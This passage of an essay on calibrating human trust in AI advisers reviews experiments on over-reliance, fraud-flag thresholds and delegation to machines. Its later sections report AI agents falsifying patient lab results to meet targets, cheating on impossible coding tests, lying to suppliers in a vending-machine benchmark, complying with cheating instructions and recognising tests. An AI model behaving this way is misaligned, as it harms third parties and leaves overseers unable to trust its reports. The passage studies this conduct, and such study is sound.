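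By this standard, people are surprisingly forgiving towards chatbots. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth reduced to the same size. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, usually a language model.

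In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who then adopted the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
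|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

These figures come from conversations, although the third experiment also tested one-line hints. The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was very unsure about, which helps explain why so many gave in. Even so, 61 per cent followed an adviser after learning four times in a row that it had been wrong. When participants received no feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

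The third experiment gave the adviser a harder task, which was to argue for the wrong answer to a final question that the participant had answered correctly with 95 per cent confidence on average. With feedback, participants relied on the adviser's record. The adviser that had been helpful was followed by 67 per cent, and the one that had been unhelpful by 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

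The 67 per cent all ended up with a wrong answer. They had calibrated their trust to the adviser's record, which was a poor guide on this question. They still had good reason to doubt themselves when an adviser with a perfect record disagreed, because across the experiments 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Specificity matters because good calibration to a machine's general accuracy offers little protection against a particular error.

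Trust in the AI advisers started high. In the fourth experiment, 83 per cent of participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who disagreed with a human. Of the participants who talked to an AI, 94 per cent guessed correctly that it was one. A helpful record raised trust only slightly, if at all. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting language models and lose it only when they see evidence of errors.

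Participants sometimes recognised a bad argument, but they did not trust the adviser less because of it. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, participants without feedback accepted 81 per cent of its right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones. But those who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical in the final conversation. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

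Participants' ratings of the adviser also did not match their behaviour. In the first experiment they rated the unhelpful adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them followed it. They also could not tell why it was wrong so often, and rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead as about equally likely. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong answers. These users had learned to doubt the adviser's ability but did not realise they should also doubt its honesty.

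The experiments have several limits. Three of the experiments used undergraduates at one American university, nobody was paid for accuracy, and each participant had only five short conversations in a single session. The AI advisers were GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. They argued for assigned answers, and might have been more persuasive if they had chosen their own answers or made their errors by accident. Feedback was either perfect or absent, whereas people outside a laboratory usually get something in between.

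### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

High stakes do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play drone operators deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously.

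In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of destinations for 650 milliseconds each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer before firing or withdrawing. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decisions were up to the participant. It disagreed with the participant in a random half of the rounds, without analysing anything.

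The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 participants. They reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and kept it in 98.8 per cent of the cases where it agreed. After the robot disagreed, 61.9 per cent of their decisions about firing also went against their initial identification. Participants' initial identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, their final identifications were right only 53.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

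Participants were less likely to reverse an answer that had been right, or to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy". Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (66 per cent on average) than those who gave in (49 per cent). Those who gave in were no surer afterwards, with confidence still at about 48 per cent. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to follow it, which suggests that they changed their minds partly because they thought it was competent and not just to be polite.

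A second experiment, with 423 people online, found even more deference. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent in those rounds. This experiment also tested whether a human-like robot was more persuasive:

| Robot | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|
| Human-like body, with speech, expressions and gestures | 67.9% |
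| Machine-like body, with the same speech | 68.9% |
| Machine-like body, with text boxes and no reactions | 65.1% |

The two robots that talked and reacted to participants' choices were slightly more persuasive, but a human-like body did not increase the effect. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that human likeness may matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in classifying images.

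Holbrook and colleagues describe these results as a strong tendency to over-trust unreliable AI. That is accurate if over-trust means more trust than the machine's reliability justifies, but participants had little chance of discovering how reliable it was, because they never learned who had been right. Suppose a participant was right 72 per cent of the time and had a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated. The two would have disagreed in four or five of the 12 rounds. The random robot disagreed in about six, and hardly anyone could detect so small a difference. Participants who were unsure of their own memory and had a seemingly competent partner had some reason to defer.

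The task also does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, as Holbrook and colleagues stress. It was a memory test with images shown for under a second, and the participants were not soldiers and could not ask the robot for evidence. The study is best read as a warning about situations in which people are unsure, cannot check the machine and do not find out later whether it was right, as is the case in many benefits decisions.

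### What reduces miscalibration

Researchers have tested many ways to bring trust into line with what machines can do, but mostly under artificial conditions. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found no field studies and only eight laboratory studies that explicitly recruited experts. They also found that weak measurement often made it hard to tell what an intervention had achieved. An explanation that raises trust, for example, improves calibration only if people trusted the system too little before.

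Feedback has the clearest effect. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, it reduced the share of people who followed an unhelpful adviser to a wrong answer from 48 to 21 per cent, but raised the share who followed a previously helpful adviser to a wrong answer from 38 to 67 per cent. Averaged over the two advisers, the share who accepted the wrong answer barely changed, from about 43 per cent without feedback to 44 per cent with it. This average understates the value of feedback, because the adviser was always wrong on the final question, so nobody could gain from following a good one. Still, someone who has learned that a machine is usually right may need more help to notice when it is wrong.

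Good feedback is also hard to get. Financial or career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and the result will depend on many other things. In a benefits office, an official who pays a fraudster may hear about it later, but one who refuses an honest claimant may hear nothing unless the claimant appeals. An official who learns only from the mistakes they hear about will come to trust the program's flags too much.

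**Explanations** should in principle help people judge individual pieces of advice, which a track record cannot do. Spillner and colleagues compared giving no explanation with showing what had influenced the AI in one of three formats: highlighted data, a bar chart or a text. All three formats gave the same information. The bar chart and the text made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while highlighting had no clear effect. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, though the estimate is very uncertain.

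The longer explanations were persuasive whether or not the AI was right. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who read a text switched to the AI's suggestion in 76.7 per cent of the cases where it was right and 73.3 per cent of those where it was wrong. Experienced participants who read a text did better, following 51.1 per cent of the right suggestions and 36.9 per cent of the wrong ones. With bar charts they did worse than chance, following 53.0 per cent of the right suggestions and 59.0 per cent of the wrong ones. These comparisons are exploratory and some of the groups are small, but none of the formats helped people reliably spot the AI's errors.

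One reason may be that people barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them to choose the plainly incorrect answer, and 87 per cent of participants who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that question, so they had little reason to look closely. Participants generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that didn't. An explanation will therefore rarely reveal a mistake that the person and the machine share. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making a model more transparent made people worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

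**Displayed confidence** can mean a machine's stated overall accuracy or its stated likelihood of being right in the case at hand. Stating overall accuracy can correct a user's estimate of that accuracy without changing what the user does. In a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. But in a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat, participants who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than those who did not.

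Reporting the machine's confidence in each case could help more, because users could see when to rely on it. Suppose the machine with 70 per cent accuracy is right 90 per cent of the time in half its cases and 50 per cent of the time in the rest. A user who is right 65 per cent of the time in both kinds of case could accept the confident advice, decide the other cases alone, and be right 77.5 per cent of the time overall, more often than either the user or the machine alone. This works only if the machine's stated confidence is accurate and the user acts on it. Recent evidence that people act on language models' stated confidence in this way is harder to find than evidence that a fluent argument persuades them.

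**Deciding first** means that users must commit to a decision before they see the machine's advice. Spillner and colleagues review several studies in its favour. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first and similar ways of making people think reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. Green and Chen (2019) found that deciding first improved joint performance. In a clinical imaging study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

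The newer experiments suggest that having people decide before they get the machine's advice is not enough by itself. All the participants whose decisions Spillner, Holbrook and Jones and their colleagues analysed had answered first, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. These studies did not report a comparison with people who saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have helped. Deciding first may also make people stubborn. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, and under-reliance was already the larger problem.

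Of these remedies, feedback has the best evidence for teaching people how good a machine is overall. None has yet been shown to reliably help ordinary users recognise a good machine's occasional errors. Other influences may work against all of them. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, for instance, advisers that flattered people early on were more likely to win them over.

### Calibrating trust in a machine's ethical capability

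An adviser's accuracy on physics questions is easy to check, but it is less clear what a machine's ethical record would consist of. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, argue that people's trust in an AI's ethical capabilities should match those capabilities. Their experiment, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured meaningful human control (roughly, whether a system responds to the moral reasons of the people in charge of it) rather than trust. But anyone who wanted to calibrate moral trust would face many of the same problems.

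The researchers asked 21 people without medical training to play a hospital doctor during a pandemic. In each session, 16 patients arrived at a hospital with three intensive-care beds and six ordinary ones. Participants first worked alone and then with an AI in three arrangements. The AI advised them on each patient, took over some patients, or decided about all of them according to instructions given in advance.

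The researchers gave participants a simplified version of Dutch ethical guidelines for allocating scarce beds, and asked an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience to judge which decisions complied with them. Overall, 54 per cent did. Compliance was highest when the person and the AI divided the patients between them, and second highest when the AI only gave advice. When the AI decided about everyone, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone.

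Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect these differences. They did not report significantly less control when the AI made all the decisions, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a real effect. This is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone to measure moral trust. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest adding questions about trust in future studies, and point to earlier research in which people kept some trust in an AI teammate even after it recommended something unethical.

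The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions matched each participant's personal values. They asked, for example, whether parents with children at home should have priority for a bed, and built the answers into the AI in two of the arrangements. But even when participants worked alone, their decisions were unrelated to the values they had stated. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that such simple questions do not make people think deeply enough about what they value. An AI that faithfully followed the answers might deserve less moral trust than its users expected, because the answers did not represent what they cared about.

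Even the nurse's judgments were an imperfect standard, because the nurse assessed each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. Some participants seem to have departed from the guidelines by giving a very ill but fairly fit patient an ordinary bed, to keep an intensive-care bed for somebody who might need it more. An AI that applied the guidelines strictly to each patient could have scored higher for compliance while leaving no intensive-care bed for the next patient.

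## Whether calibrated trust makes joint results ethically acceptable

An official whose trust in the fraud program is perfectly calibrated knows how often its flags are right. One reason to want such officials is that they should treat claimants better than officials who trust the program too much or too little. That hope rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Users with calibrated trust rely on a machine when, and only when, it does better than they would.
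2. Such reliance makes the joint result at least as good as either could reach alone.
3. A result that good is ethically acceptable.

Each of the three holds only under certain conditions, and several of those conditions have nothing to do with trust. A department that wants fair decisions may therefore need to do more than teach its staff how good the program is.

### From calibrated trust to the right reliance

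People who want to rely on a machine only when it outperforms them must know how well it performs and how well they perform themselves. Calibrated trust requires only that they judge the machine accurately. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people recruited online to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and loan applicants, with help from a statistical risk score. Participants judged both the score's accuracy and their own poorly, and they did not adjust their reliance on the score to its accuracy, regardless of how the researchers presented it.

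Users who know both figures may trust the machine the right amount and still rely on it too much or too little, because they can't always act on what they know. They may lack the time, like the official with forty requests to clear by five o'clock. A manager may have ordered staff to refuse every flagged request unless a supervisor signs it off. A doctor may know that a program reads scans better than they do, yet overrule it because the hospital's insurer covers the doctor's judgement and not the program's.

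The stakes also affect reliance. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021), 43 people chose between doing a task by hand and delegating it to an automated agent. The tasks involved automated driving in a city, a hospital or a warehouse, and participants received information about the agent's reliability. Reliability seemed to matter a great deal, but the setting and the degree of risk also significantly affected their choices. Someone who cares only about which option performs better has no reason to switch when the stakes rise, because a mistake does more harm whoever makes it. People might have a reason to switch if they doubt the reliability figure or think a human should make some decisions regardless of it.

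The premise is easier to defend as a claim about what users would do if nothing prevented them. An employer can help make it true by giving staff enough time, authority to overrule the machine, and protection from blame when they use that authority sensibly. Staff who lack these cannot make up for it by trusting the machine more accurately.

### From the right reliance to the best joint result

The claim that the right reliance gives the best joint result is close to a theorem. Suppose the cases fall into several kinds, the machine and the user each have an error rate for each kind, and the user always goes with whichever rate is lower. Together they then make no more errors on each kind than either would make alone, so they make no more errors in total.

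The theorem assumes that the user can tell the kinds apart. Suppose 1,000 people apply for something. The machine is right for 95 per cent of a group of 800 but only 70 per cent of the other 200, perhaps because its designers had less data about them. The user is right for 80 per cent of each group.

| Who decides | Errors in the group of 800 | Errors in the group of 200 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
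| The user decides every case | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 200 |
| The user always follows the machine | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 |
| The user follows it only for the large group | 40 (5%) | 40 (20%) | 80 |

The machine is right 90 per cent of the time overall. A user who knows only this figure has calibrated trust in the machine as a whole, and does well to follow it every time, since the user is right 80 per cent of the time without it. Doing so halves the number of errors, but it wrongs 20 more people in the small group than the user would have wronged alone.

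Following the machine only for the large group produces fewer errors in total than following it for everyone, and leaves neither group worse off than it was with the user alone. A utilitarian might accept 20 extra errors in one group in exchange for 120 fewer in the other, but that trade is unnecessary here. Avoiding it requires the functional specificity that Lee and See described and some way of knowing which group an applicant belongs to. The overall accuracy figure that suppliers tend to publish would not reveal the extra errors in the smaller group.

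Even the best of the three arrangements leaves the small group with four times the error rate of the large one, which may be unfair. Having the user decide every case would equalise the rates, but it would wrong 120 more people in the large group and help nobody in the small one. Equal rates therefore seem a poor reason to give up the machine. The small group has a better complaint if the designers could have improved the machine for them at a reasonable cost and did not. If the machine were 85 per cent accurate for them, for instance, following it would reduce the errors in their cases from 40 to 30. The two groups might also be citizens and foreigners. Sending only the foreigners' applications to a human being would then mean treating people differently by nationality, which discrimination law may forbid even when it helps the foreigners.

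The calculation also assumes that the user stays as accurate as before. Someone who used to decide 1,000 cases and now decides only the 200 difficult ones gets much less practice. If their accuracy fell below 70 per cent, they would do better to follow the machine for the small group too, and that group would again have 60 errors.

People can make a machine's results less fair when they use them. In an experiment with risk scores for criminal defendants, Green and Chen found in *Disparate Interactions* that participants who saw the scores made worse predictions than the scores alone. Participants also responded to the scores differently by race, raising their predictions of risk for black defendants and lowering them for white defendants. Checking the program for bias before a court bought it would not have revealed this disparity, because it came from how people used the program.

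### From the best joint result to an acceptable one

If users are free to act, can tell the cases apart and treat every group alike, they and the machine together make as few errors as they can. The joint result may still be unacceptable, because a count of errors treats all errors as equally bad.

Suppose 5 per cent of benefit claims are fraudulent, and a test gives the right answer for 90 per cent of honest claimants and 90 per cent of dishonest ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are fraudulent, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest claims, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32 per cent, are correct. A department could truthfully advertise the test as 90 per cent accurate even though about two-thirds of the people it flagged were honest.

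An official who refused every flagged claim would make 100 mistakes, wronging 95 honest claimants and paying 5 fraudsters. An official who ignored the test and paid everyone would make only 50. If the best policy is the one with the fewest errors, officials should ignore fraud altogether. Few departments would accept that, since paying 50 fraudsters also does harm. Whether it does more harm than refusing 95 honest people is a moral question, which officials can't settle by knowing how accurate the test is.

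A percentage that is correct overall can also be wrong for some groups of people. If only 1 per cent of claims in a region were fraudulent, then out of 1,000 claims there, the test would flag 9 of the 10 frauds and 99 of the 990 honest claims, so only 8 per cent of flags would be correct. An official who had correctly learned the national figure of 32 per cent would trust flags from this region about four times too much, although the test is as accurate there as anywhere else.

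### A threshold for acting on a flag

Decision theory offers a way to take the harm of each mistake into account. Let p be the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent, C1 the harm of wrongly accusing an honest claimant and refusing their claim, and C2 the harm of paying a fraudulent one. Refusing the claim does harm only if the claimant is honest, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C1. Paying does harm only if the claimant is a fraudster, so its expected harm is p × C2. Refusing is better when

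(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which is the same as p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If refusing an honest person and missing a fraud are equally bad, the official should refuse only when fraud is more likely than not. If refusing an honest person is ten times as bad, the probability of fraud should be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A flag that is right 32 per cent of the time falls below both thresholds. It would justify refusal only if missing a fraud were more than about twice as bad as refusing an honest person.

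Further evidence can bring a claim above the threshold. If a second test of the same quality also flagged the claim, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the probability of fraud would rise from 32 to 81 per cent, still below the threshold at ten to one. A third such flag would raise it to 97 per cent. Real tests often use the same data and make the same mistakes, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence of fraud.

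The threshold depends on the action as well as the evidence. Asking a claimant for another payslip does far less harm than refusing the claim. If a short delay for an honest claimant is a tenth as bad as a missed fraud, and the payslip would settle whether the claim is fraudulent, the threshold for asking is only 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The same flag could therefore make it reasonable for an official to ask for a document but not to refuse payment.

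A less likely harm can be the more important one to avoid. Liehner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has an 80 per cent chance of hitting a tree and killing its one passenger, and a 20 per cent chance of hitting a crowd of five. Hitting the tree is four times as likely, but the expected number of deaths is 0.8 for the tree and 1 for the crowd.

The rule does not supply the values of C1 and C2, and the people who usually set them, such as a minister or a software supplier, are not the people who go without rent money. It also allows some honest people to be refused. Among claims that only just reach the 91 per cent threshold, about one refusal in eleven would be wrong. Someone who starts from claimants' rights may object that the department owes each claimant evidence about their own case and a chance to answer it, whatever the probability. A utilitarian can often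 agree in practice, because hearing the claimant is an easy way to find out who is honest.

Defenders of the argument could reply that a "good" result should mean one in which harms are weighed and fairly spread and rights are respected. Such a result would be acceptable, but the earlier steps don't show that calibrated users will reach it. These users know how often the machine is right, but they can't tell from that how bad each mistake is or who should bear the harm. "Good" therefore means "accurate" in the argument's claim about what calibration achieves, but "acceptable" in its conclusion.

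### Accurate trust in the service of a bad aim

So far the official has wanted to treat claimants fairly. But Lee and See define trust by whether a machine will help achieve the user's goals, so a user who wants to cheat can be right to trust a machine that cheats well. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rent-setting program that engaged in unlawful price fixing and whose marketing promised "every possible opportunity to increase price". Landlords who trusted it to raise their income judged it correctly.

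Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments on how delegating a task to a machine affects honesty. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and received one US cent for every point reported. The true total was 35, but someone who reported ten sixes would get 60 cents. In the first study, with 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and the others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional, and about half of those offered it chose to delegate. The two studies had nearly the same results.

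| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported them | About 95% |
| Participants wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Participants chose example data from which the program learned | About 50% |
| Participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Only about 15 per cent of those with the dial set it fully to accuracy. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without spelling out how, because this spares them from seeing themselves as dishonest. Poor understanding of the machine is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of example data would do, the most common answers were accurate. A person who turned the dial to profit and expected more money trusted the program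 about the right amount.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models, and the models' compliance led to more cheating. In the die-roll task, participants did not request clearly more cheating from the models than from the human agents, but the models complied much more often. Human agents carried out between about 25 and 40 per cent of the instructions for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task. In a second task, where participants reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60 per cent of such instructions. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's message that forbade misreporting outright. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective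 for most of the models.

Extending calibration to moral trust, so that users also learn whether a machine is honest, does not ensure ethically acceptable results, because users may want a dishonest machine. Köbis and colleagues tested something close to this in a supplementary study, in which participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, because of their dishonesty, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

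### Whether newer machines refuse to cheat

The language models in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of newer models mostly measure something slightly different, whether a model will break rules to reach a target without being told to break them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs of this kind. In one job, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. Another 25 had a laboratory result just above the limit. Minimax-M2.7 treated these results as probable typing errors and overwrote all 25 with invented ones.

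Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21 per cent of runs and Grok 4.20 in 63 per cent. Describing the result as desirable rather than required did not reliably reduce violations, and GPT-5.5 broke the rules slightly more often under the softer wording. A hospital manager who looked only at how often the recruitment target was met would have rated some of the models with the worst violations highly.

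Some of the latest models do much better. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions that faced coding tasks which they could not complete honestly, because a test contradicted the instructions. The models cheated in 64 per cent of 2,640 attempts, and threatening them with shutdown made little difference. The rates changed abruptly between versions:

| Model | Released | Cheated | Told the user about the conflict |
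|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | 57% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 0% | 87% |

Trust calibrated to GPT-6 Sol would have been miscalibrated for GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out in the same month. Asking the model how it would behave would not have helped much. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose the dishonest shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas but then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks.

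Good behavior on one task is also weak evidence of good behavior on another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on the impossible coding tasks, but it lied when its task was to make money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year to earn as much as possible. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the figure up. By that standard GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any other model in the comparison, so lying was not necessary to do well.

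A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine test and recalled details from the paper describing it. Its conduct there may therefore not show how it would run a real shop. Real losses might also tempt it to behave badly. In *Claude Coke*, by Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026), agents ran simulated companies. Many went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could lead the agents to choose different and sometimes harmful tools.

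Machines that refuse to cheat would protect third parties even from users with bad aims, which calibrated trust cannot do. But users choose their machines, and some will prefer one that obeys them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people pick AI agents to deal with other people on their behalf. In the model, moral agents increase cooperation at first, but can gradually reduce the number of people who prefer to cooperate, which lowers demand for moral agents. No experiment has yet shown this effect, but the possibility is a reason not to leave the choice of machine entirely to users.

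### Users who profit from a machine's mistakes

A person who had no particular wish to cheat can also be tempted when the machine errs in their favour. But many safeguards rely on people to correct the machine's mistakes when they notice them.

*Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments that tested this assumption. The researchers' slides, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), describe the game. Player A has ten units of money, and player B can take some of them. In one version, player B and an algorithm each name an amount, and player B receives the smaller of the two. The algorithm can therefore limit how much a greedy player takes. In the other version, the algorithm names its amount before player B does. The smaller amount still counts, so if the algorithm names a large amount, player B can take less by naming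 a smaller one.

People playing as player B asked for about as much when an algorithm was there to restrain them as when another person was. When player B was there to restrain the algorithm, people took advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them, because they gained from letting those decisions stand. They could see exactly what the algorithm had asked for, so they didn't need to estimate its reliability, and better calibration would have changed nothing.

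Krügel and colleagues conclude that the human should usually make the decision and the machine should check it. That is sensible where the person is likely to gain from an error, but it works only if the machine's standard of fairness is sound, so it would not help much in a department that had set the standard wrongly. An official whose bonus depends on the number of refusals stands to gain from false flags, much as player B does from a greedy algorithm, and the department could remove that incentive by changing the bonus.

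### The harm of rejecting a better machine

Ignoring machines is also unsafe. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a user who distrusted the machine and decided every case alone would make 200 errors instead of 80. The 120 extra people wronged would have as much reason to complain as the victims of over-trust, but they would probably never find out, because a mistake that the machine could have prevented looks like ordinary human error and lacks the record left when someone follows a machine's advice. Professionals may also fear punishment for following AI advice that turns out to be wrong.

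Medicine may soon offer large examples. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of the company's own study of its diagnostic program, MAI-DxO, which also appeared in *Science*. The program and a group of doctors worked through simulated cases. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
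|---|---|---|
| 304 very difficult published cases | 83% correct | 36% with textbooks and internet searches, 22% without |
| Cases from US emergency departments | 80% correct | 47% |

If those rates carried over to real patients, a doctor who did not use the program would correctly diagnose 47 fewer of every 100 difficult cases. The difference is likely to be smaller, because the doctors tested were generalists, whereas hospitals usually pass such cases to specialists or teams, as the same report notes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Until the results are available, a doctor has good reason to consult the program on a puzzling case, but not to replace a specialist with it.

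Waymo, which runs driverless taxis on public roads, calculated in September 2026 that they had been in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a somewhat smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06, over about 50 million miles. The two studies counted different kinds of crash, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the taxis crashed far less often in both.

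Someone who takes the wheel because they wrongly think a driverless taxi is more dangerous puts themselves and others at risk, including pedestrians who had no say in the decision. But a good average can hide a weak spot here too. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California took the taxis off its freeways and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Both the company's figures and the state's decision could be right. A taxi that is much safer than a human driver on most streets may still be unsafe near roadworks, and a ban limited to freeways preserves most of the benefit.

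People who distrust a machine often mean well. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, describes users who try to improve an AI's decisions because they want to contribute something, but make them worse. People are entitled to make many decisions about their own lives less accurately than a machine would. This is harder to justify when the errors harm a patient or a claimant, and a preference for using one's own judgement is a weak justification to offer someone whose cancer the program would have found.

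### What calibration contributes

Given the objections to the original argument, calibrated trust alone is not enough to make a joint result ethically acceptable. It still makes an acceptable result more likely when users can act on it, their aims and the machine's purpose are acceptable, and somebody has weighed the harms of each kind of mistake and checked how those harms are spread across groups. The trust must also fit the kind of case at hand, not just the average case. The rights of the people affected must still be respected, including their right to challenge the decision, and someone must be accountable for it.

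Under those conditions, calibration supplies the probability used in the threshold rule. An official might believe that refusing an honest claimant is ten times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. If the official thinks that 95 per cent of the flags are right, they should refuse all 140 flagged claimants under the rule, although 95 of them are honest. If the official knows that the figure is 32 per cent, they should ask for more evidence instead. The official's values are the same in both cases, but far fewer honest people go without their money in the second.

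A department can sometimes protect claimants even when its officials' trust in the program is poorly calibrated. It could forbid staff to refuse anyone because of a flag alone, so an official who overrated the program would still have to find other evidence. But whoever wrote that rule would have to know how often the flags were wrong to know that it was needed.

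## Taking moral advice from machines

A department can investigate a sample of claims to find out how often its fraud flags are wrong. Moral advice is much harder to score. Suppose the official discovers that a claimant left a £300 gift from a sister off the form. The rules allow the official to refuse the advance or to pay it with a warning. The official asks a chatbot which would be right, and it recommends paying. The official may later learn whether the claimant was hiding anything else, but that would not settle whether leniency was right given what the official knew at the time. So it is unclear what record would show how much trust the chatbot deserves.

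Such questions are probably common. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in early 2026. It describes people asking AI for help with dating, investment and hiring, and confessing moral failings to chatbots that play spiritual guides or even gods.

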